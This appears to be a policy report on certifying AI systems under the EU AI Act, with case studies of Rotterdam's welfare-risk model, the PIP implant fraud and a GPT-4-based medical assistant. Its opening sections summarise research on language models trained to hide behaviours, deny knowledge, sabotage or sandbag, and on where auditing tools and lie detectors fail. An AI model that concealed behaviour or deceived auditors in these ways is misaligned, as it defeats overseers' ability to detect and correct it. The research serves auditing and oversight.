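Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested a similar case. They trained a language model to give advice suited to a woman, or in another version a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender. Tools that translate activations into words could pick up the gender even during the denial. However, the researchers got better results without looking inside the model, by writing the first words of its reply, such as "My secret is", and letting it continue. An AI auditor using this kind of prompting succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. The activation tools usually improved on reading the replies alone, but by less, and one of them sometimes produced words for both genders.

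People can't play an auditing game again once they know the answer, so researchers have used AI agents instead, as in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Sheshadri and colleagues used such an agent to compare tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could submit ten guesses per investigation. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second model to write many different openings for the target to continue, and with these the agent succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs.

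No internal tool did as well. One that shifts activations in a direction associated with honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed false leads. The results also depended on the models' training. The internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training in concealment, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training in concealment. That is discouraging, because a certifier would most want the tools to work on the latter.

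Some of these failures were the agent's fault. For one model that cheated on programming tasks, an internal tool pointed to features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human expert might have investigated those features instead.

The experiment closest to a regulated product is in *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026). The researchers trained language models to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving low doses to Asian patients. An AI auditor saw ten biased answers, questioned the model and wrote down its guess at the bias. Across 163 models, all three tools that use the model's internals improved the auditor's score for the racial bias, but one of them lowered it for the age bias.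 Questioning alone worked best on models that tended to mention the bias in their written reasoning.

*Pando* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained 720 models to make decisions by a hidden rule based on ten pieces of information, much as a lending system might. When a model explained its decisions truthfully, questioning it worked at least as well as every internal tool. Internal tools should matter more when explanations are missing or false, but most of those in the study performed poorly despite their access to the model. The training may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method, and one internal tool improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability.

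Later work therefore supports Casper and colleagues' point that a model's activations can reveal things its answers conceal, but it does not show that auditors with white-box tools generally find more than auditors who ask good questions. The successful questioners also needed more than a chat window. Starting the model's reply for it requires control over the exact text the model receives, which many products don't offer. A certifier testing a system built on a language model should ask for that control, since granting it reveals far less than sharing the weights.

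### What testing from outside can settle

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum needed for a meaningful audit. They compare it to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with the weights can also inspect every part. They argue as much against relying on documents as against demanding the weights. Two models trained on the same data by the same procedure can behave differently, because the result also depends on factors such as the random numbers used to start training. Documents about the data and the procedure therefore can't establish how the finished model behaves, so someone has to run it.

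Testing from outside also has practical strengths. The company does not have to disclose its design, and the auditor can try situations that have not yet occurred. The same test works on different kinds of model, so a certifier can repeat it after retraining or use it to compare competing products. An auditor can easily repeat a test thousands of times on software, whereas human recruiters would tire and might behave better when watched.

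Cen and Alur accept that this is not always enough, because outputs don't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. To decide how much more access an auditor needs, they suggest treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the system complies, and sets how often the test may wrongly reject or accept it. The auditor can then calculate what further evidence the test needs instead of negotiating it.

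Goyal and colleagues, who include Cen, have since measured what more access adds for three kinds of question. They trained a separate program to carry out each audit and varied how much of the model's internal activity it could access, without giving it the weights.

The first question was how differently a model treats two groups on average. In tests on 1,650 small classifiers, more queries generally reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, while more internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. For a requirement about error rates in different groups, a certifier should ask for more test cases before asking for the weights.

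The second question was whether a developer had returned the model's real answer or substituted its answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score and internal activity helped considerably. Cen and Alur's claim that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice therefore holds only if the auditor knows that the answers come from the right model. A certifier can often make sure of this by running the product on its own equipment, even if it can't read the weights. If it tests over a connection to the provider's servers, the provider could substitute answers.

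The third question was whether a language model's reply was a lie. The detector's score is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 examples but none of the model's activations, the detector scored 0.90 on average. With 100 examples and the activations of the layer nearest the output, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 examples and the same activations, it scored 0.98. Adding activations from deeper layers barely improved the score. A provider could supply the activations of a single layer without disclosing the rest of the model, and a certifier could reasonably request them as further evidence before it meets the legal conditions for seeing the weights.

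The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. Even with full access to the activations and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, more internal access made the results worse, probably because the detector had learned the peculiarities of its training examples.

### How far the evidence applies to EU assessments

Most of these experiments use language models with flaws that researchers planted through a short, narrow course of extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary with the training method, and that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviour also help with behaviour that arises naturally. This could bias the results for or against internal tools. Narrow training can leave obvious traces in a model's activations, which makes internal tools look more effective than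 they are. Cywiński and colleagues got unrealistically good results from internal tools for this reason in an earlier version of their study, and changed the training data to correct it.

Interpretation is also uncertain. Some newer tools use a second model to describe activations in ordinary language, but *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites earlier research in which half of the free-form descriptions were too generic to check. A notified body has to give detailed reasons when it refuses a certificate, and a reason as vague as "the model's activity suggests a concern with authority" would not hold up on appeal. An internal finding is most useful as a lead that the certifier then confirms by testing the system's behaviour.

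Audits can work well when a flaw isn't concealed. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and cleared two sound ones. But full access to a model does not guarantee success. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), testers with that access still misjudged three out of five models.

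The hardest step is extending these findings from language models to the systems that notified bodies will assess under Annex VII, which are mainly biometric. The methods that beat the internal tools in these experiments don't exist for face recognition, because nobody can ask such a system to explain itself or start its reply and let it continue. The gradient search that Casper and colleagues describe works especially well on images, because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts. The comparisons of auditing tools above hardly cover this kind of search, so they probably understate how useful the weights are for assessing biometric systems. A certifier would have its best case for requesting the weights on robustness, after ordinary tests have failed to settle whether small changes to a photograph can produce a false match.

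## Rotterdam's welfare model, audited first from documents and then from the model file

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help decide which welfare recipients to investigate. Unlike the models in the experiments above, it had no planted flaw that researchers could use to check whether an audit was right. The city's audit office reviewed the system in 2021 and warned that it might be biased. In 2023, journalists who had obtained the model file published measurements of the bias.

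### How the model selected people

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people, too many to re-examine regularly. The consultancy Accenture helped the city build a model to choose whom to examine, and the city took over its development in 2018. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the version used in 2020 and 2021. That version used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, money problems and command of Dutch. According to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), Pulitzer Center's copy of the main story Lighthouse produced with the magazine WIRED, 54 of these were caseworkers' subjective judgements. Caseworkers could also write general comments, but the model received only a 1 if there was a comment and a 0 if not, so praise counted the same as criticism.

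The model was trained on data about 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule. It was a gradient boosting machine made of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no tests, such as whether the person is a woman, and produces a number based on the results. During training, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. The tests, their cut-off values and the numbers at the ends of the branches are equivalent to the weights in a neural network.

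The city ranked recipients by score and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of the highest-ranked each year. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. The city objects to calling this a fraud investigation. The mayor and aldermen describe it in a letter to the council as a periodic interview that mostly uncovers mistakes (Gemeente Rotterdam, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers*, 2023). But the model was trained on records that put honest mistakes and deliberate fraud in the same category.

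### What the audit office concluded

The audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published its report in April 2021. The summary, *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"), criticises the city for not clearly assigning responsibility for the algorithm. Nobody could trace how the city had settled ethical questions, and recipients could not find out what part the algorithm had played in their selection. The office also saw a risk of biased results, for example because the model used low literacy, which can act as a proxy (a stand-in) for something else, such as a migrant background.

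The city had said that it checked whether the model's inputs were useful and non-discriminatory. According to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the audit showed that the city needed to record these checks better. Without such records, an auditor can't judge how carefully the checks were done.

Under its research manual, the *Onderzoekshandboek*, Rekenkamer Rotterdam's researchers are entitled to all the documents and records they consider necessary, which could arguably have included the model file. But the summary gives no results from running the model. It reports a risk of bias without estimating how many people were affected, or how strongly. A list of inputs can't provide those estimates, because training determined whether poor Dutch would raise a score, and by how much.

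Even so, the review led the city to accept all six of the office's recommendations and stop using the model, more than a year before the journalists published anything about its scores. The city told them that its own tests had found bias it couldn't remove. The decision to withdraw the system therefore didn't require anyone outside the city to see the file.

### How the reporters got the file

Lighthouse sent more than a hundred freedom-of-information requests to public bodies across Europe. Rotterdam soon released the source code, the list of inputs, its performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. According to the reporting team's account, Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the code showed how the city had trained the model, but the reporters could not calculate any scores because the trained model was missing.

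Rotterdam withheld the model file for about a year. Like the other authorities, it relied on an exemption for information that would make offences harder to detect, and argued that fraudsters could use the model to avoid being flagged. The reporters replied that hardly anyone can change their legal age, the most influential input. This argument is good for age and gender but weaker for inputs that recipients can control, such as how often they email the city.

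The two sides also discussed compromises. At one point, the city agreed to let the reporters run tests on the real data, on an offline computer in its basement, and take away only totals, but it later backed out. An independent committee heard the reporters' appeal in September 2022, and its chair asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later, the city agreed to hand over the file.

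The city still refused to release the training data, for privacy reasons, and sent charts of each input instead. The reporters found the actual records, without names or phone numbers, in the code behind the charts. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident.

None of the dozens of other cities the reporters contacted gave them as much as Rotterdam did. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how American authorities have been no more open. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, obtained contracts that required the supplier of a fraud-detection system to deliver validation tests. When it asked for the test results, the agencies refused or called them confidential.

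### What the tests showed

The reporters first ran the real training records through the model and compared groups. Like the city, they treated the top 10% of scores as high risk. Parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall, so about 17% of parents counted as high risk.

Parents may differ from other people in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show that the model penalised parenthood. The reporters therefore made copies of the whole data set and changed only parenthood, giving everyone one child in one copy and no children in another. When everyone had one child, the share flagged was only about 11%, so most of the gap between parents and others came from other characteristics that parents tended to have, such as past relationships.

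For gender, the same method had the opposite result. Women scored 0.01 higher than men on average, but the difference was almost 0.02 when only gender was changed. Other characteristics had partly offset the model's penalty for being a woman. Language had a larger effect. Someone with poor Dutch on all the related inputs was about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as the same person with good Dutch.

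To see how characteristics combined, the reporters altered individual profiles step by step. They turned a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam into "Sara", a single mother who struggles to pay her bills. A higher rank meant a higher risk, and anyone ranked above 27,000 was likely to be investigated.

| Profile | Places moved | Rank out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical man | – | 16,815 |
| Now a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
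| With two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Sara crosses the cutoff only at the last step, so no single characteristic explains her selection. The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes, because the decision trees can apply different tests to women than to men. The ranks are approximate because the city had given the reporters only the average and spread of its real scores, and they simulated the scores of the other 30,000 people from those two numbers.

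The reporters could not test whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others, because the city withheld the results showing which people in the data had broken a rule. If young people broke the rules more often, an accurate model would give them higher scores. But past investigations are an unreliable guide to who breaks the rules, because the city had chosen whom to investigate partly through tips and checks on particular groups.

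Evidence on overall accuracy came from the city's own papers. An internal evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. The city's random checks found a problem in about 21% of cases, so the model would have found one in about 32%, and roughly two in three people it selected would have done nothing wrong. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018) describes a pilot of an earlier version, in which the city ended or reclaimed benefits in about 40% of the high-scoring cases and 30% of a control group. It ended benefits altogether in 22% of the 151 high-scoring cases and 9% of the controls. An AI ethicist consulted by the reporters called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh, because the model had some predictive value, but many people went through an intrusive check that found no problem.

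### Which findings needed the file

| Finding | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| The model used gender, age, Dutch skills and caseworkers' opinions | List of inputs |
| Age had by far the most influence | The city's evaluation |
| The model was only moderately better than chance | The city's evaluation |
| The training data included 52 people under 27, when about 880 would have been representative | Training data |
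| Poor Dutch made a person about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged | A way to run the model and see its scores |
| Which questions and cut-offs produced a particular score | Model file |
| Whether the model was wrong more often about some groups | Past investigation results for each group |

Perhaps the worst defect was in the training data. Being young raised a person's score more than anything else, yet the model had learned this from almost no young people. An auditor could have found the problem by reading the city's evaluation and counting the young people in the training data.

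The group comparisons required a working model, but the reporters mostly used the file as a black box. They could have produced the same figures with an online interface that accepted any profile and returned the score. Having the file also let them publish the model so that others could check their work.

They also needed the source code to test the model on realistic inputs. From the code and the data, they worked out more than 130 rules linking the inputs, for example that a parent must have at least one child. Without these rules, a tester would have entered impossible combinations of inputs.

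Reading the model file would be better than queries for finding jumps in the score over a narrow range of values. The reporters tested the number of days at an address at 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, so they would have missed a score that jumped at 400 days and fell back at 500. The file contains every cut-off, and 500 trees of at most nine questions each have no more than 4,500 in total. A short program could list them all, which makes this model much easier to inspect than a large neural network.

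Good documents could have replaced much of the reporters' work. The city told them it had run similar tests and found some groups over-represented among high scorers. An assessor who insisted on seeing those results would have learned of the disparities while the model was still in use. But some official descriptions of the model were unreliable. In 2021, a city alderman said there was no bias in its inputs or outputs. *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the government's Algorithm Register, still states in its automatic English translation that the algorithm did not process information such as age. Anyone with the list of inputs can see that this is wrong.

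### The successor, and Amsterdam's attempt

Rotterdam tried to build a better model. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city planned to train it only on people it had selected at random, and to use a technique that would let staff explain each person's score. The city abandoned the attempt because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills would act as proxies for origin.

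Amsterdam had a similar system, Smart Check, which screened new welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports asked for its documents and code in January 2023, and the city complied immediately. The model used only 15 inputs, none of them gender or ethnic background, and was of a type designed to be easy to explain. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals. Unlike Rotterdam's, these totals showed whether applications had deserved investigation.

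They also showed that the definition of fairness determines which group the model treated worse. In an early trial without consequences for applicants, the model flagged about 53 of every 100 applicants without Dutch nationality, 18 of them wrongly, and about 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly. Foreign applicants were therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged. But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on foreign applicants, so by that measure the model treated Dutch applicants worse.

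Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It gave some training cases more weight than others, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared in tests. Then it used the model on real applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The city ended the project that November. Amsterdam found the problem by checking the results of live use, which no inspection of the model before launch could have supplied.

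The reporters had to trust that the city's totals were genuine. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. A certifier using such an arrangement should at least ask for a fixed copy of the test data and a record of each run.

### How the AI Act would treat such a model

Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. This probably includes a model like Rotterdam's even if it only selects people for interviews, because the interview checks whether the person is still entitled to the money. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but not if they profile people, and in its own assessment Rotterdam classed the model's planned successor as profiling.

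From December 2027, a city that develops such a model for its own use will be both provider and deployer. It will assess the model itself under internal control, without a notified body. Public authorities have until 2030 to bring systems they already use into compliance, but Rotterdam could hardly have relied on that extension because it developed a new model every year, sometimes with different techniques.

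A market surveillance authority would have access to the training data, including the investigation results that Rotterdam withheld from the reporters. An equality body that suspects discrimination can ask the authority to organise tests of the system if the documentation is not enough. Those tests could repeat the reporters' method of changing one characteristic at a time, and the equality body would not need its own copy of the model.

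## The PIP breast implants, certified from documents and announced inspections

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) told its certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, that it filled its silicone breast implants with a medical gel from the supplier Nusil. From October 2002, it filled many of them with an industrial silicone that nobody had approved for use in the body. TÜV Rheinland was therefore working from documents that were false on the most important point, what the implants contained. The implants kept their CE marking until 2010.

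### What TÜV Rheinland reviewed

PIP followed a procedure in the EU's old medical device directive that resembles Annex VII of the AI Act. The notified body assessed the manufacturer's quality system, examined a file on the product's design, and then audited the manufacturer periodically. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, gives the dates. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, approved the quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval three times. The EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, so PIP also had to submit its design file. It did so on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland certified the design on 15 March, less than three weeks later.

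By then, PIP had been using the industrial gel for more than a year. The file described an implant filled with Nusil gel, so even a careful reader could not have learned from it which gel the factory was using.

TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). That account comes from the German courts, which also found that the certifier never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant examined. The French courts heard different evidence about the records, which largely explains why the two countries' cases went differently.

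### How PIP hid the gel

Before each announced visit, PIP switched production to the approved silicone and hid all signs of the industrial gel, according to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court. PIP also removed its purchases of that gel from its purchasing database. The auditors received a design file, batch records and manufacturing instructions that all referred to the approved gel, according to the certifier's own statement, TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

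But PIP did not falsify its records of Nusil purchases. The purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. The auditors visited that November. They later told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was much harder than it sounds. PIP bought seven other Nusil gels and made other kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much the year's production needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. The certifier argued that nobody does this without a reason to suspect fraud. The work would have been tedious, and old stock could explain one year of low purchases. But the certifier's argument is harder to accept for a year with no purchases, and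 the auditors could have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly.

### How the fraud came to light

Doctors noticed that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). The French health products agency inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the unapproved gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and a court convicted its managers of fraud in 2016.

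About 300,000 women in 65 countries are believed to have received the implants. About 30,000 of them were in France, where the agency counted more than 7,500 ruptures, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. Health authorities in several countries recommended removing the implants as a precaution, even from women without symptoms.

In the case behind the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), TÜV Rheinland argued that the rupture rate reported for 2002 to 2007 was around 0.04%, no worse than for other makers, and that the agency saw an increase only at the end of 2009. If so, patients' complaints gave little indication of the problem for most of the time that PIP was using the gel.

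### What the Court of Justice decided in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. Under the directive, such a body "may" do some of these things, and the Court left it an appropriate degree of discretion. But it had to be alert, and if there was evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate was still justified. Otherwise, its duty to withdraw unjustified certificates would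 have no effect.

The Court also held that notified bodies are involved to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim compensation from one.

This reasoning probably carries over to the AI Act, which also requires notified bodies to suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate when a system no longer complies. A notified body with evidence of a fault could be obliged to use powers that are normally optional, which might include its power to access the model if other reasonable means of checking compliance had failed. The AI Act doesn't say when a notified body must compensate people harmed by a certified system, so liability would probably depend on national law again.

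### How the liability cases ended

Schmitt lost her case in the Bundesgerichtshof's final ruling, *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017). The lower court had found regular announced visits sufficient because nothing had aroused suspicion. In 2020, the Bundesgerichtshof considered a health insurer's claim for about €50,000, the cost of further operations on 26 women. It decided that the rules on notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, so a certifier that breaks them can be liable. It did not decide whether TÜV Rheinland had broken them, and sent the case back to a court in Nuremberg.

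In France, a commercial court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV Rheinland liable and ordered it to pay more than 13,000 women €3,000 each, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Women could receive more after individual assessments. A later ruling awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

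A Paris appeal court also found the certifier liable in 2021. It relied on the gel purchases and on serious faults in sterilisation and complaint handling that the auditors had recorded. They had played down these faults and recommended keeping the certificate. Many of the auditors worked for TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary, which had grown close to PIP and set the certification fee.

In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the findings of fault in both cases but sent the question of compensation to an appeal court in Lyon, because each judgment was inconsistent about dates. The Aix court had made TÜV Rheinland pay for implants certified from April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris court had held it liable from September 2006, although it had found that the purchase records were already suspicious in 2004. The criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud, as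 the company points out, but a victim of fraud can still have been negligent.

The French rulings relied on purchase records that the auditors had checked. This gives certifiers an incentive not to open business records, because under *Schmitt* they then have less evidence to act on. The AI Act limits this problem for the technical documentation, because a notified body has to examine it and can't easily claim to have missed a contradiction there.

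### What the Medical Devices Regulation changed

The EU adopted the Medical Devices Regulation in April 2017, two months after *Schmitt*. Its Annex IX made several optional checks compulsory. The table compares that annex, as adopted, with Annex VII of the AI Act.

| Check by the notified body | Medical Devices Regulation, Annex IX | AI Act, Annex VII |
|---|---|---|
| Routine audits | At least every 12 months | Periodic, with no minimum frequency |
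| Unannounced audits | At least every five years | Not mentioned |
| Tests of the product after certification | Required on samples from production or the market | Allowed during audits |
| Comparing materials bought with products made | Required for the highest risk class, where appropriate | Not mentioned |

The last row closely fits what PIP's 2004 accounts showed. To keep auditors from becoming too close to manufacturers, the regulation also generally bars a lead auditor from attending audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Supervision of the notified bodies became stricter too. Experts from the Commission and other member states help assess a body before its own state designates it, and the national authority must then check its work regularly.

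A notified body assessing AI in a medical device already has these tools. The notified body for a face-recognition system has only those in Annex VII, which lets it enter the provider's premises but doesn't specify whether it must give notice. A cautious notified body could write unannounced visits into its contract, but it would risk losing customers.

Public authorities have more power. Under the EU's general law on market surveillance, they can inspect premises without notice, buy products under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act lets the authorities use these powers remotely where appropriate.

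### What a sample test would be for software

An inspector can take an implant from a warehouse, cut it open and have a laboratory analyse the gel. But each implant is made separately, so one good specimen is weak evidence that the next is good. Copies of a model are identical, so findings from one copy apply to all of them, provided that customers receive the same model.

The certifier therefore first has to check that the model in use is the one in the file. If a hospital or police station runs the software on its own machines, the certifier can compute the installed model's cryptographic fingerprint and compare it with the one recorded at certification. A program does this in moments, and nobody has to interpret the weights or take them away. If the model runs on the provider's servers, a fingerprint alone doesn't prove which model is producing the outputs.

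The French courts thought an unannounced visit would have exposed PIP because its staff would not have had time to hide the drums of gel. A software company, however, can redirect its traffic to another model while the inspector is signing in. The certifier would do better to test the system as an ordinary customer receives it, without the provider knowing which queries come from the certifier.

The second part of a sample test is to measure performance on data the provider has never seen. Suppose that, according to its file, a face-recognition system fails to recognise 1% of people who are in the database. The certifier collects 2,000 new photographs of enrolled people, taken in the conditions the system is meant for. If that figure is right, about 20 should fail, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 30. If 50 fail, the certifier has strong evidence that the reported figure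 doesn't hold in these conditions. The provider may have lied, replaced the model, or tested it on photographs that were too easy, but the certifier can demand an explanation without knowing which.

AI training also leaves records comparable to those of the gel purchases. A provider might state that it trained its system on 500,000 photographs licensed from an agency, with a balanced mix of ages and skin colours. The certifier can ask the agency how many photographs it supplied and compare the claimed training runs with the bills for computing time. Both checks still rely on documents, but these come from companies with less reason to lie than the provider.

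### How far the comparison goes

The evidence of PIP's fraud was inside its implants, as supporters of access to the weights could argue, but the purchase records pointed to the fraud without anyone opening one. A laboratory that did open one would have had to compare the substance inside with the one named in the file. For a model, a fingerprint allows the same kind of comparison. Searching the weights for an unknown fault is a different and much harder task, and it is most useful when the provider doesn't know about the fault either, whereas PIP knew about its fraud. A dishonest provider could also pass an inspection of the weights by preparing a clean model for it, much as PIP prepared for its audits.

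The case counts more strongly against the opposite view, that a complete file and well-audited procedures are enough. TÜV Rheinland had the file and did the audits, yet for years it did not discover the gel. Most errors in AI documentation will probably be honest mistakes or wishful thinking rather than fraud, but an independent test of the product can catch all three.

Such tests may matter even more for AI than for implants, because AI failures can be harder to notice. A surgeon who treats women with ruptured implants may notice that one brand keeps failing, but someone wrongly rejected at a face-recognition gate may learn only that it didn't open.

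## A medical assistant certified on top of GPT-4

Prof. Valmed, a German program that advises doctors on diagnosis and treatment, relies on GPT-4, a language model from the American company OpenAI. Unlike PIP, which lied to its certifier about what was inside its implants, Prof. Valmed's makers openly told theirs, the notified body MDC, that they had not built this central part of their product and did not fully control it. MDC still certified the program as a medical device in March 2025. OpenAI had not released GPT-4's weights, so neither the makers nor MDC could have inspected a copy.

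The fullest public account of the assessment is *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device*, in which the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health summarizes a webinar with the makers.

### How Prof. Valmed answers a question

Prof. Valmed uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and the language model writes an answer from them. Its library contains about 2.5 million guidelines, handbooks, regulatory documents and other medical texts. According to co-founder Heinz Wiendl, GPT-4 contributes only "the conversational and the combinatorial power", while the quality of the content comes from the library.

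The exact design isn't public, but most systems of this kind work in a similar way. The system first cuts its documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. When a doctor asks, for example, which drugs are safe for a pregnant woman with multiple sclerosis, the system turns the question into numbers too, picks the closest passages and sends them to the model with an instruction to answer only from them. The model writes the answer and cites the passages it used.

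Such an answer can be wrong because the library lacks the latest guideline, or because the search returned passages about another drug. GPT-4 can also misread the right passages, or fill a gap with something it learned in training. Inspecting the weights could help only with GPT-4's own errors.

Public sources disagree on which model the system uses. Hardian Health says it is "GPT 4.0", while Aguilar names GPT-4o, a later model, in *Europe certified a medical LLM tool* (2025), a newsletter from the health news site STAT. Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* that the exact model is not publicly known.

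### What the certifier received

Prof. Valmed is in risk class IIb, which covers medium- to high-risk devices such as ventilators and infusion pumps, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*. Software belongs in this class if a medical decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health. A notified body has to assess every class IIb device before it goes on sale.

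*Medical co-pilot* (2025), a press release from the German technology association VDE, reports that VDE's consultants helped the makers set up the quality management system and write the technical documentation. A testing company that VDE had founded with the state of Hesse developed and tested the software. Manufacturers normally do their own testing or pay for it, so MDC's review was the main independent check.

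The exchanges with MDC took 18 months and involved thousands of pages of documents. No established method existed for evaluating such a product, so the makers proposed one and had to convince MDC that it made sense. They first asked the system hundreds of questions, several times each, to check whether its answers were consistent. They then compared it with board-certified specialists in several fields, and finally had medical professionals from different backgrounds try it. None of these phases, as Hardian Health describes them, compared patients whose doctors used the tool with patients whose doctors did not.

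The makers tested the assistant on around 900 questions and reported a "safety index" of 0.26. Hardian Health explains this as a very low risk of harm if someone followed the advice directly, but gives no formula or scale, and no published definition has been found. The number could therefore mean very different things. If it is a percentage, about two of the 900 answers were dangerous. If it is an average on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (potentially fatal), the answers scored 234 points in total, which could mean 234 answers with a risk of slight harm or 58 potentially fatal ones. MDC presumably knew the definition, but a hospital considering the product can't interpret the figure from the public account.

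The number of questions also limits what such a test can show. Even if none of 900 randomly chosen questions had produced a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 300, at 95% confidence. The makers offer the product for all medical specialties. If they had divided the questions equally among 20 specialties, each would have had 45, and the true rate in a specialty with no harmful answers could still be as high as about 6%.

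Kirschner and colleagues report that the methods and results of the certification tests are not public. EU law doesn't require the makers to publish them, because the Medical Devices Regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, the highest class.

### Software of unknown provenance

In the webinar, the makers described GPT-4 as "software of unknown provenance", a term from IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software. The term covers ready-made software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device, such as operating systems and code libraries, as well as older software without adequate development records. GPT-4 qualifies because it is a general-purpose product, even though its developer is known.

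The standard's demands increase with the harm that a failure could cause. If the software could injure someone, the manufacturer has to:

- record the component's name, maker and exact version;
- specify what it must do, how well it must do it, and what hardware and software it needs;
- check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could be dangerous;
- consider its failures and unexpected results in the risk analysis, and add protection where necessary;
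- plan for upgrades, fixes and the end of the supplier's support.

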